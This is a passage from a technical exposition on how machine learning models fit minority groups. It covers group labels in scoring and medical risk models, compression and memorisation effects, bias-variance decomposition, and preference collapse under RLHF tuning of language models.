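A model can take group membership as an input and still be unable to represent the group's pattern. The scoring sheet with one fixed penalty for a gap and one fixed bonus for minority membership is an example. Fitting it to all 1,000 applicants with squared loss gives a bonus of 20 points, the true difference between the group averages. The penalty is 0.97 × 50 + 0.03 × 10 = 48.8 points, close to the majority's 50 and far from the minority's 10.

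| Minority applicants | True share who repay | Group-blind model | Scoring sheet with group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 90% | 90% | 109.4% |
| Gap | 80% | 41.2% | 60.6% |

The sheet correctly predicts the minority's average of 85%, but its two predictions are much too far apart, and one is above 100%, which is impossible. Logistic regression would keep the predictions below 100%, but it would still apply the same penalty to both groups. Knowing the group makes the prediction better for minority applicants with a gap and worse for those without one.

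*Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) gives a more extreme example, in which one feature perfectly predicts the outcome in both groups but in opposite directions. A linear classifier has a single weight for that feature, so it can't be more than 50% accurate in both groups at once, even if group membership is an input.

Dwork and colleagues define the cost of coupling as the largest possible difference, over all data distributions, between the loss of the best shared classifier and the loss of the best set of separate classifiers. They prove that this difference is at least 1/4 for linear regression, linear classifiers and decision trees of limited size.

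For linear classifiers, the proof uses two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no feature whose meaning reverses between them. The shared classifier gets at least one of the four equally common combinations of group and feature value wrong. If the minority made up only 3% of the data, the classifier could get the whole majority right and still get half of the minority wrong, but its overall error would fall from 25% to 1.5%.

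Neural networks can represent complicated patterns, but smaller ones may need more training to learn the minority group. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Bachoc and colleagues, the catch-up overcost (the extra training needed to learn the minority) at the most severe imbalance was about three times as high for the smallest network as for the largest, though it did not fall steadily as network size increased. This is evidence that small networks learn the minority more slowly, but it does not show that they can never learn it.

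### What happens when developers shrink a model

Developers often compress a network so that it needs less memory and computation to run. Pruning removes some of its weights or layers, and quantization stores the weights less precisely. If the network relied on spare capacity to fit rare patterns, compression should reduce its accuracy on those patterns first.

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, tested how pruning affects networks trained to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men 0.85%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. But the rate at which the networks wrongly labelled people as blond rose by 49.5% of its original value for men and 6.3% for women.

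That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. The men's rate started at 0.93%, so it rose by less than half a percentage point. A network that applied the usual pattern for men would also make the opposite mistake and miss blond men. But the rate of such misses rose by 8.4% for men and 40.3% for women, though the networks had already missed 63% of blond men before pruning. Hooker and colleagues also found more direct evidence. The images whose usual label changed after compression showed rare attributes disproportionately often.

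Newer studies are mixed. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) removed layers from the audio component of a speech-recognition system and retrained the part that connects it to a language model. Removing two of the 32 layers lowered the overall word error rate from 21.6% to 21.1% but raised the rate for Black speakers from 27.2% to 28.1%. After eight layers were removed, the gap between Black and Asian speakers' error rates had grown from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points, but both rates had nearly doubled, so the ratio between them had hardly changed.

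The study shows that pruning can improve average performance while harming one group. It doesn't link that harm to the group having few examples, because Black speakers supplied more of the test recordings than any other group and the researchers had no ethnicity labels for the training recordings. In separate tests on English, Danish and Dutch recordings, differences between accents did not clearly widen.

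In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) compressed three language models and asked them about famous and obscure subjects. On one set of questions, contrary to the expected pattern, the compressed models kept a larger share of their original accuracy on obscure subjects than on famous ones, although they still answered more questions about famous subjects correctly. A second set gave less consistent results. The obscure questions that the original models got right may have been unusually easy to guess, which would make the compressed models more likely to get them right too.

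### The case for using group membership

If a shared model averages two patterns, one response is to train a separate model for each group, which Dwork and colleagues call decoupling. They tested it on about 45 datasets, using an arbitrary yes-or-no feature to define the groups, and found that it reduced the loss on many of them and increased it much less often. Their method also let each group's model learn from the other group's data at a reduced weight. Without that data, separate models did significantly worse than a shared one on a number of datasets.

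*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* provides evidence from real groups, using a model that helps decide how often women are screened. Without race and ethnicity, the model predicted 39% fewer advanced cancers among Black women than occurred, and 28% more among Asian women. When race and ethnicity were included, the predicted totals matched the observed ones in both groups.

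Matching totals is a weak test, because predicting the group's average for every member would also pass it. The effect on screening is more informative. Removing race reduced the share of Black women's advanced cancers that fell in the intermediate or high risk categories from 75.3% to 47.5%. Among Asian women, the share rose from 6.1% to 16.7%. Including race therefore directs more screening to Black women, whose risk the model without race understates. But the model with race flags fewer of the Asian women who develop advanced cancer, so better calibration for a group does not guarantee more care for its members.

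A race term can also be useful without any biological difference between groups. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* considers family histories that are less complete for Black patients. A blank entry is weaker evidence of low risk for Black patients than for white patients, but a model without race treats both blanks the same way. Adding race improved calibration, and Black participants made up 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1%.

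### How a group label can harm the group

Adding a group label usually improves average performance, but it can make performance worse for some groups. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) gives an example with 101 people. Young men and old women have a positive outcome, while old men and young women have a negative one. Without group labels, the best classifier predicts a negative outcome for everyone and makes 50 errors.

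Adding sex and age as separate inputs cuts the errors to 24, but all 24 are young women, whom the first classifier had classified correctly. Young men and old women are both more likely than old men to have a positive outcome, so a model that adds the effects of being young and being female gives young women the highest score.

Suriyakumar and colleagues found similar effects in medical data. In a sleep apnea dataset of 1,152 people, adding sex and age group to the model lowered the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4% but raised the training error for women over 60 from 19.3% to 21.9%. In four of six clinical datasets, the standard way of adding group labels to a logistic regression significantly increased the test error of at least one group.

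However, they used a 10% significance level. With four to six independent groups and no correction for multiple tests, each dataset would have a 34–47% chance of at least one false alarm even if labels harmed nobody. The four positive results are therefore better evidence that harm can occur than evidence of how often it occurs.

The effect of adding a group label depends on how the model uses it. For patients with acute kidney injury, adding sex and race to a shared model that predicts death raised the error for Black men by 2.7 points, while a separate model for Black men lowered it by 15.6 points. But on another dataset, separate models raised the error for HIV-positive patients over 30 by 10%. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* found that adding race improved calibration and reduced missed recurrences among minority patients, but that separate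 models didn't help further, probably because the groups were small.

The 2024 diabetes study shows a limit of simple labels similar to that of the lender's scoring sheet. Including ethnicity reduced the underprediction of risk for the small groups. But in every logistic regression the researchers tried, the high predictions for these groups were still too high and the low ones too low.

### Legal limits and the kidney formula

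The law may prohibit a model from using a group label even where the label would improve predictions. Dwork and colleagues note that some jurisdictions bar the use of different methods, or different weights, for protected groups in tasks such as hiring. The rules vary by country and by use. Developers may still need the label for testing, and Suriyakumar and colleagues argue for collecting data on race to measure a model's performance even when the model doesn't use race.

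The best-known dispute in medicine is over the estimated glomerular filtration rate, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood. Doctors calculate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and the equation used to include a correction for race. *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension* reports that the correction gave Black patients estimates that were too high, which can delay referral to a specialist and transplantation. For example, if doctors referred patients whose estimate was below 20, a correction of 15% would raise an estimate of 18 to 20.7 and postpone the referral. After the work of a national task force, a revised equation left out race.

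Including race in the breast cancer model raised Black women's estimated risk and made them eligible for more screening, whereas including it in the kidney equation made Black patients look healthier and could delay their treatment. Errors of the same size can therefore do very different harm depending on their direction.

In the kidney case, research by Hsu and colleagues, cited in *A Primer in Precision Nephrology*, found that creatinine levels correlate with African ancestry. They suggested using genetic ancestry instead of race, which reflects it poorly. A race term gives everyone with the same recorded race the same correction, whatever their ancestry, so it recreates the averaging problem inside the group. Researchers have also considered replacing creatinine with cystatin C, another substance in the blood. If cystatin C has the same relationship to kidney function in every group, the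 equation needs no group label, just as the lender needs none after learning the reason for each gap.

### Facts that decide whether a label helps

If people with the same features have the same outcomes in every group, a group label can only add noise, so this is the first thing to check. If their outcomes differ, the difference may come from the records, and the remedy depends on which records are flawed. A race term can compensate for incomplete family histories, because these are inputs to the model. But if doctors underdiagnose a disease in one group, a model trained on their diagnoses will learn that the group has a lower risk, and a race term will make it reproduce the underdiagnosis more exactly.

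Where the difference is real, the choice between a shared and a separate model depends on how much the groups differ and how many examples the minority has. Dwork and colleagues derive a bound under which a group's model should ignore everyone else's data once the group has at least

(2/Δ²) × ln(2N/δ)

examples. N is the number of candidate classifiers, δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, and Δ limits how much the difference in error between any two candidates can vary from group to group.

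The lender has four candidate predictors, because it can approve or refuse applicants with a gap and, separately, approve or refuse those without one. Approving applicants with a gap instead of refusing them raises the majority's error rate by 10 points and lowers the minority's by 30, so Δ is 0.4. With δ at 5%, the lender would need records from 64 minority applicants before it could ignore the majority's records.

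The lender has only 30 minority records. With that many, the bound is tightest when each majority record gets about 13% of the weight of a minority record. The estimated repayment rate for minority applicants with a gap is then about 47%, so the lender would still refuse them. The bound is cautious because it has to hold for any data with the same Δ. In their experiments, Dwork and colleagues instead chose the weight by cross-validation, which tries several values and keeps the one that works best on held-out examples.

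## When minority examples are too few: memorising and learning

A model can classify every minority example in its training data correctly without learning the minority's pattern. Suppose the lender's records include each applicant's date of birth and the exact dates of every job. These details are nearly unique, so a flexible model can use them to memorise whether each of the 15 minority applicants with an employment gap repaid (12 did and 3 defaulted). A new minority applicant with a gap matches none of the memorised details, so the model uses the majority's 40% instead.

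With a 50% threshold, this model is right for all 15 applicants in the training data but for only 20% of new minority applicants with a gap, because it refuses all of them. The representative predictor approves everyone in both sets and is right for 80% of each. Training accuracy therefore wrongly ranks the memorising model above the representative predictor, even though the memorising model is still stereotypical for anyone who applies after training.

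### An experiment with more and more trees

Bachoc and colleagues showed this difference in an experiment on the Adult income data. They used XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. The minority was high-income women, about 3% of the training data. They added ten trees at a time and recorded accuracy on the training data and on separate test data.

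| Training time | Minority, training | Minority, test | Majority, training | Majority, test | Overall, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 55.3% | 52.6% | 88.9% | 88.1% | 86.8% |
| 7.7 seconds | 67.3% | 60.0% | 90.7% | 87.8% | 86.8% |
| 38.0 seconds | 79.9% | 59.8% | 93.1% | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| 82.9 seconds | 85.3% | 59.6% | 94.2% | 86.8% | 85.8% |

After 7.7 seconds, with nine tenths of the training time left, minority accuracy rose by another 18 points on the training data but did not improve on the test data. Overall test accuracy fell by a point. The test percentages are consistent with a total of 532 high-income women, of whom the model correctly identified 280 at first, 319 after 7.7 seconds and 317 at the end. The gap between training and test accuracy also grew for the majority, but by the end it was only 7 points, compared with 26 for the minority.

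This minority is unusual because its definition includes the outcome, a high income. "Minority accuracy" is therefore the share of high-income women whom the model labels as high earners, and a model that gave everyone that label would score 100%. Between the first two rows of the table, the model correctly labelled 39 more of these women, but its errors on everyone else rose by about the same number. That could happen if the model had become more likely to predict a high income for anyone, so even the early gain may not mean that it became better at predicting women's incomes.

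A low detection rate doesn't prove that a predictor is stereotypical either. If 40% of the women with certain features have high incomes, the representative predictor gives each of them a 40% probability and, with a 50% threshold, identifies none of the high earners. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, 2018) trained a different tree-based model on the same dataset, and it identified about 61% of high-income men and 55% of high-income women. Much of the gap between the minority's 60% and the majority's 87% in the XGBoost run is probably because high earners of either sex are hard to identify.

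Bachoc and colleagues advise developers to train for longer and use larger networks, but warn about misleading correlations in very large models. Training for longer did not keep helping in the XGBoost run, where minority accuracy on test data stopped improving early. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Bachoc and colleagues report that minority accuracy eventually caught up on test images as well as training images. Most of their catch-up overcosts use training accuracy, though, so they measure how long a model takes to fit its minority examples, which may not make it more accurate on new ones. The same doubt applies to the networks of Mustapha and colleagues, which ended up fitting nearly all of their training examples.

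Longer training is worthwhile only while accuracy on held-out minority examples is still rising, which is hard to check when the group is very small. If the lender held out 10 of the 30 minority applicants, only 20 would be left for training, and 10 are too few to measure accuracy precisely.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen and colleagues split a group's error into parts that have different causes. Their method imagines repeating the whole training process many times, each time with a fresh sample of the same size. Under squared loss,

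expected error in a group = noise + bias + variance,

where each part is an average over the group's members:

- Noise is the squared distance between the outcome and the true rate. It remains even if the predictor is perfect.
- Bias is the squared distance between the true rate and the average prediction over all the repetitions.
- Variance is the squared distance between a single prediction and that average prediction.

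"Bias" here is a statistical term and does not imply prejudice. The true rate is the rate among people with the same features in the same group, so a group-blind model's failure to tell the groups apart counts as bias.

For minority applicants with a gap, the noise is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 whichever model the lender uses. The group-blind model predicts 41.2% on average, so its bias is 0.388², or 0.151. Its variance is only 0.0005 because it averages over 500 people. A model that estimates the rate from the 15 minority applicants alone has no bias and a variance of 0.16/15, or 0.011.

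More minority records would reduce the second model's variance. They would do little for the group-blind model, because reducing its bias requires a more flexible model or information that separates the groups. Noise falls only if the lender records something new about each applicant. Knowing the reason for each gap, as in the previous section's example, would reduce the minority's noise from 0.16 to about 0.14.

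Chen and colleagues also prove that if the noise differs between two groups, a model can have equal expected errors in both only if it has more information or adds avoidable bias or variance. A developer who equalises the errors without new information therefore makes predictions worse for at least one group.

Variance is the easiest part to estimate, because a developer can retrain the model on resampled data. Noise and bias are hard to separate when there are many features. But noise is the same for every model with the same inputs, so it cancels when the developer compares two models, and the comparison can show which has more bias. The parts don't add up as simply for accuracy as they do for squared loss, because variance can lower the error rate. If a model's usual answer for some person is wrong, variation between training runs sometimes produces the right answer by luck.

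### Large models and memorised exceptions

Variance explains why a small group's predictions are unreliable, but not why they lean towards the majority's pattern. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) offered an influential explanation in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They studied models with far more parameters than they need to fit every training example, on data that contain a shortcut. In Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a model can classify most pictures correctly from the background alone. The minority groups are waterbirds in front of land and landbirds in front of water. In CelebA, the celebrity photographs that Hooker and colleagues also used, most blond people are women, and the smallest group is blond men.

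Sagawa and colleagues gave each group the same total weight during training. On CelebA, their smallest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training images and 25.6% on the test images. The largest networks made no training errors and had a lower average test error than the smallest, but their worst-group test error exceeded 60%.

The explanation is that large models tend to choose the solution that requires the least memorising. One simulation used 3,000 examples, 90% of which followed the shortcut, so a model that relies on the shortcut has about 300 exceptions to memorise. The features that actually determine the answer were much noisier. In this simulation, the best rule based on them alone would misclassify about 16% of the examples, or 476, so relying on the shortcut requires less memorising. When half of the examples contradict the shortcut, it leaves 1,500 exceptions. In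 that balanced version of the simulation, large models did better on the worst group than all the small ones.

Later work narrowed the claim about size. Sagawa and colleagues had found that without extra weight on small groups, worst-group error was high for models of every size. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied this unweighted training across several types of image and text network. Larger models never did clearly worse on the worst group. Among networks already trained on other data, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and on a language task, and the largest version of one network had about 18% less worst-group error on Waterbirds than the smallest. Networks trained from scratch gained nothing from size. So the advice to use larger networks has some support, mainly when the model is pre-trained and the developer doesn't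 reweight the groups.

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) studied how memorising affects the rest of training. They built a problem with a shortcut that the model learned quickly, which was right for 90% of the training examples, and a feature that it learned more slowly, which was right for all of them. In one version, the inputs contained only these two features. The model learned the shortcut first, but its errors on the minority then pushed it towards the reliable feature, and it ended up right about new examples from both groups.

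In the other version, each input also contained random numbers unique to that example, which the model used to fit the minority examples one by one. Once a model fits an example with confidence, that example contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so training no longer pushed the model towards the reliable feature. The model failed on new minority examples despite a training loss of zero. Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this result for linear models with many such random features. A shortcut therefore doesn't always make a model fail on the minority, but when the model can memorise the minority examples, the late phase of training, which is supposed to correct its errors on them, can end without improving its predictions on new cases.

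*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence on where in a network the memorising happens. The researchers trained a network on Waterbirds, then switched off up to three of its channels, the filters that pick out visual patterns. Training accuracy shifted by as much as 12 points in a minority group and by at most about 2 points in the majority groups, while minority accuracy on test images stayed relatively stable. We would expect this pattern if the channels stored particular training images.

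However, this network hadn't memorised its minorities thoroughly. It was right about only 48% of the training pictures of landbirds on water, and 36% of the test pictures. Predictions may also be less secure in a group with 48% accuracy than in one with 97%, so almost any disturbance could change more of them. The experiment supports the idea that a few channels are unusually important for small groups, but it is weaker evidence that memorising causes most of those groups' errors.

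### One shared model or one for each group

Training a separate model for each group prevents the majority's data from skewing predictions for the minority, but also from improving them. The lender's applicants with a gap show when this trade-off is worthwhile. The table keeps the majority's true repayment rate at 40% and varies the minority's. Errors are bias plus variance, excluding the noise that no model can remove. The last column is the difference in error between the groups under a shared model, divided by the difference under separate models. Subramonian and colleagues call a ratio above 1 "bias amplification".

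| Minority's true rate | Minority's error, separate model | Minority's error, shared model | Ratio of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.0160 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.0167 | 0.0099 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 0.0107 | 0.1510 | 14.8 |

When the groups are alike, the shared model is better for the minority because it learns from 500 people instead of 15. It is still better when the true rates differ by 10 points, and the lender would need about 27 minority applicants with a gap before a separate model did better. When the rates differ by 40 points, the shared model's bias is far larger than any reduction in variance. Chen and colleagues saw the first kind of case in preliminary tests, where separate classifiers raised the error rates of both groups.

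Subramonian and colleagues work out the same comparison for models with many parameters. They use a linear regression whose inputs first pass through a random mixing step. This model is a simplified stand-in for a neural network with one hidden layer, and the width of the mixing step sets the number of parameters. They derive formulas for each group's test error from the group sizes, the variation in the features, the noise in the outcomes, and the numbers of features and parameters relative to the number of examples.

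Their formulas show that pooling can widen the difference even when the groups are equally large. Suppose there are 500 examples from each group, more than 1,000 features, and a different true rule in each group. A model is most erratic when it has just enough parameters to fit every training example, including the noise. The separate models reach that point at about 500 parameters, and the shared model reaches it at about 1,000. Pooling therefore looks helpful near 500 parameters and harmful near 1,000. It stays harmful as the shared model grows, and the harm is greatest when the number of features is close to the number of examples.

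The effect of longer training also depends on model size. When there are three quarters as many features as examples, the ratio starts near 1. Further training raises it in models with more parameters than examples and mostly lowers it in models with fewer. In the larger models, longer training can therefore increase the disparity it is meant to remove.

Training one model on both groups narrows the accuracy gap between them when they follow the same rule but one has noisier data. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then mislabelled 5% of the red training digits and 25% of the green ones. A network trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red digits. A single network trained on both did about equally well on the two colours, because it learned the shared rule from the cleaner red labels.

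The ratio compares differences, so a shared model could lower it by making predictions worse for the group that was better off. The theory also assumes that the features are roughly normally distributed and that both groups are large, so its formulas are least reliable for very small minorities such as the lender's. For these groups, a direct comparison on held-out data is safer.

### When the task is harder for one group

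A model can perform worst on a group even when it has enough examples of that group. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, point out that under-representation affects only bias and variance, not noise, which often differs between groups of patients.

One of their main examples is a 2020 study by Larrazabal and colleagues, who trained models to recognise diseases in chest X-rays. Even when trained only on images of women, the models did worse on women than on men for some conditions, including a collapsed lung, so a shortage of women in the training data can't explain the result. Petersen and colleagues suggest that breast tissue obscures part of the image. Other tasks may be harder for one group because the outcome depends on something nobody measured, such as hormone levels that fluctuate more in women.

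Larrazabal and colleagues also found that models trained on data where one sex was rare did worse on that sex than models trained on it alone. Both explanations can therefore hold in the same dataset. By contrast, Petersen and colleagues found in a study of Alzheimer's disease that replacing some of the men's brain scans with women's slightly improved results for both sexes. They suggest this can happen when the groups share a pattern and one group's examples are less noisy.

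Error also did not follow group size in the intensive-care data that Chen and colleagues studied. They predicted deaths in hospital from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the total and White patients made up 71%. Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates, 10.9% and 10.3%, yet the model's errors for the two groups were very different.

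Wrong labels can also make a model look less accurate for one group when it isn't. Suppose a model is right about 90% of patients in each of two groups, but a random fifth of the test labels in one group are wrong. Measured accuracy in that group is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. Petersen and colleagues cite a study that found the most label noise among the oldest patients in standard chest X-ray datasets. Systematic errors, such as the underdiagnosis mentioned in the previous section, can instead hide a real difference in accuracy, because a model that repeats the doctors' mistakes will appear accurate on test labels from the same doctors.

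In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) varied the proportions of men and women in the training data, keeping the outcomes balanced, to see how difficulty and group size interact. They treated a group as harder if models trained on equal numbers of men and women did worse on it. For hair colour in CelebA, men were the harder group. Compared with equal numbers, training on 80% men and 20% women reduced the accuracy gap between the groups by 3.4 points and raised overall accuracy by 0.45 points. For chest X-rays, where women were slightly harder, the best mix was 40% men and 60% women.

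These results count against the assumption that equal numbers are always fairest, but they conflict less with the shortage explanation than they first appear to. Accuracy on men's photographs improved when the models had more of them, which would not have happened if those photographs were harder only because of noise. The models evidently still had too few for the task, even at 50%. Claucich and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their measure. A group whose members vary more needs more examples to cover it, so a poor result with equal numbers may reflect too few examples rather than a harder task.

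They also tested ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks that differ only in their random starting points. Averaging removes the part of the variance that comes from those starting points, and it should help most where variance is greatest. With the 80–20 mix on CelebA, an ensemble of 20 networks raised accuracy by 1.5 points for men and 0.7 for women. But all 20 networks learned from the same examples, so an ensemble can't add a pattern that is missing from them.

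### How error falls as a group's data grow

Training on samples of increasing size helps to separate these explanations. Chen and colleagues fit a curve of the form

error in group a = αₐ × nₐ^(−βₐ) + δₐ,

where nₐ is the number of training examples from the group. The first term shrinks as the group grows. The constant δₐ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, which consists of noise and any lasting bias. If α is 1, β is 0.5 and δ is 0.10, the error is 30% with 25 examples, 20% with 100, 15% with 400 and 11% with 10,000. A group near the start of such a curve lacks data. One that is already close to its δ needs better features or a different model.

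On the Adult data, the false negative rate is the share of high earners that the model missed. The difference in this rate between men and women fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Based on the fitted curves, a difference of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data, along with a difference of about 8 points in the false positive rate. In a third task, predicting book ratings from review text, the curves suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented gender could remove the difference. These predictions are uncertain because δ is hard to estimate while the first term still dominates.

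Esther Rolf and colleagues extended the approach in 2021 with curves that depend on both the number of examples from the group and the total number of examples. According to *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025), Rolf's team found that the best mix of groups varies between datasets and is often unequal. Both teams report that the fitted curves can be unstable. Alloula and colleagues found that small changes in the data altered the curves substantially, and used straight lines instead.

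Their own experiments kept the total amount of data fixed and varied one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They repeated this for many ways of dividing the examples in four datasets of images and text. In the three real-world datasets, going from 0% to 100% raised accuracy by anywhere from nothing to about 14 points. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its training data included them. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it hadn't trained on any of them. Groups that started out rare or with poor results didn't reliably benefit more than others.

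However, a model given zero examples of a group in these experiments had probably still seen some. Each model first trained on a random sample of the original dataset, which would normally include members of every group, and the mix varied only in a second round of training. A flat line therefore shows that additional examples made no difference, but not that the model never needed any.

Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the training data matters when the model represents its members differently from everyone else. They compare how the model's internal representations are distributed in the two groups, among people with the same outcome. The distance ε between the distributions is the largest difference in the probability of any event. A classifier built on these representations labels some region of them as positive, so its detection rates in the two groups can differ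 by at most ε. This limit holds for any mix of examples used to train the classifier, as long as the representations stay fixed. If ε is 0.02, changing the mix cannot make the detection rates differ by more than two percentage points.

Across their experiments, groups with more distinct representations were more sensitive to their share of the data, though the evidence that distinctness causes this sensitivity is preliminary. The lender's groups are distinct in this sense even though gaps are equally common in both. Among applicants who repay, 69% of the majority and 53% of the minority have no gap. Among those who default, 14% of the majority and 33% of the minority have none. The distance is therefore about 0.19, so the theorem offers the minority little protection.

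## How language models come to give the majority's answer

A numerical prediction can show that people differ. The lender's 41.2% means that some applicants with an employment gap repay and others don't. A language model produces text, and a single written answer usually doesn't show that some people would have answered differently.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for a drink suggestion, with coffee and tea as possible replies. Suppose 90% of people prefer coffee and 10% prefer tea. Neither reply is wrong, so a representative predictor is a model whose probabilities match the spread of preferences in every group. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software around it usually draws words at random according to those probabilities. Whether the model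 ever suggests tea therefore depends on the probabilities, and the tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant can change them drastically.

### How preference tuning removes the minority's answer

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to give each reply a score r that predicts the raters' choices. Further training then raises the language model's average score. The reward model usually follows the Bradley–Terry formula:

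chance that a rater prefers A to B = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

If 90% of raters prefer coffee (A) to tea (B), the formula gives 90% when r(A) − r(B) = log 9, or about 2.2. A reward model with this difference is perfectly accurate about the pool of raters.

The language model is then trained to maximise

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model).

The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they began. Penalising it keeps the model from drifting into odd text that happens to score well, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, so

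odds of A against B after tuning = starting odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β).

The table applies this formula to a model that starts with equal odds.

| Penalty weight β | Odds if raters split 90–10 | Odds if raters split 51–49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 81 to 1 | 1.08 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| No penalty | B never appears | B never appears |

At a weight of 0.1, a model that answered the question once a second would suggest tea about once every 110 years. The reward model's scores correctly record a 90–10 split, but the tuning pushes the model to maximise them.

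Xiao and colleagues call the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse", and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates the case with no penalty as a theorem. Xiao and colleagues' main argument, however, is about the starting odds. If the starting model favours coffee by 99 to 1, tuning with a weight of 1 multiplies those odds by 9, to 891 to 1. If the starting model never suggests tea, no reward for tea, however large, will make the tuned model suggest it.

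Xiao and colleagues looked for skewed starting odds in Llama-2-7B, a small open model, by comparing pairs of its replies to the same prompt. The starting model often gave one reply nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. But a reply's probability shrinks with every word, so a long reply is almost always far less probable than a short one, whatever it recommends. These odds therefore reflect wording more than opinion. Santurkar and colleagues, in a 2023 study that Xiao and colleagues cite, found more direct evidence that language models often assign more than 99% of the probability to the dominant opinion on a survey question.

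Developers usually stop training before it reaches the best solution, which reduces the effect. Xiao and colleagues argue that early stopping can't remove it, because the solution that training moves toward is still skewed. They replaced the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the best solution reproduces the reward model's split. In Llama-2-7B, the mismatch between the tuned model and the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57, still far from zero, and the average reply became more than twice as long.

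### One reward for people who disagree

A model can reproduce the raters' split without being right about each group. Suppose 90% of users always want coffee, 10% always want tea, and raters have the same preferences as users.

| Model | Suggests coffee | Coffee drinkers satisfied | Tea drinkers satisfied | All users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight 0.1 | Almost always | 100% | 0% | 90% |
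| Penalty weight 1 | 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Knows each user's group | To coffee drinkers only | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model with a weight of 1 matches the pool exactly, but it satisfies fewer users than one that always suggests coffee, and it still disappoints nine in ten tea drinkers. It resembles the lender's group-blind full-data predictor, which is right about the pool as a whole but wrong about the minority. Only the last model is representative, and it needs some information about the user's group. For a single suggestion to an unknown user, the majority's answer may well be the best choice. Collapse does more harm when a user wants to know the spread of answers, as in a summary of public opinion.

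The third row follows the principle of MaxMin-RLHF. *MPO* (2025) explains that this method uses several reward models for different preferences and maximises the lowest expected reward. It protects small groups by ignoring their size, so tea would get half the suggestions even if only one user in a thousand wanted it. *MPO* points to practical limitations of this method and proposes mixing preferences in a separate step after training. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) is closer to the last row, because it learns each user's preferences through a guided dialogue. It also describes distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible rewards for a reply instead of one score, so disagreement among raters stays visible.

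*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that, for any RLHF algorithm, there is a population whose average reward differs from the algorithm's estimate by an arbitrarily large amount. For example, suppose 90% of raters value coffee 5 points above tea, and 10% value tea 10 points above coffee. On average, coffee is ahead by 3.5 points. If the tea drinkers instead valued tea 1,000 points above coffee, tea would be ahead by 95.5. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, the tea drinkers choose tea at least 99.99% of the time in both cases, so the comparisons look the same.

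Methods that account for differing preferences also assume that people report them honestly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that raters may gain by misreporting their preferences. *Position* (2026) supports representing diverse values but argues that developers must first set a minimum standard, which would rule out many preferences that people hold.

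### When the prompt names the group

Companies and researchers increasingly ask language models to answer surveys as if they were particular people, such as a 61-year-old woman in Florida with a bachelor's degree. The prompt states the person's group, so the model does not have to infer it. The model can still ignore the group label and answer as the majority would, like a stereotypical predictor. It can also rely on the label too heavily, which is closer to a stereotype in the everyday sense. Changing only the label in the prompt helps distinguish these two errors.

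*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that a language model largely ignored the demographic identity given in its prompt. The arrangement of 169 demographic groups inside the model partly matched the real differences in their opinions. But swapping the whole identity in the prompt shifted the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error, and the shift was not towards the new group's real answers.

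Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found the opposite in most of their tests. They gave 11 open models eight earlier answers from each real survey respondent and the demographic record of a different, randomly chosen respondent. People earning at least $100,000 are 45 percentage points more likely than people earning $30,000–50,000 to own stocks or similar investments outside a retirement account. In the median model, the difference was 51 points between respondents labelled with those two incomes, but 2 points when the researchers grouped the same answers by the respondents' real incomes.

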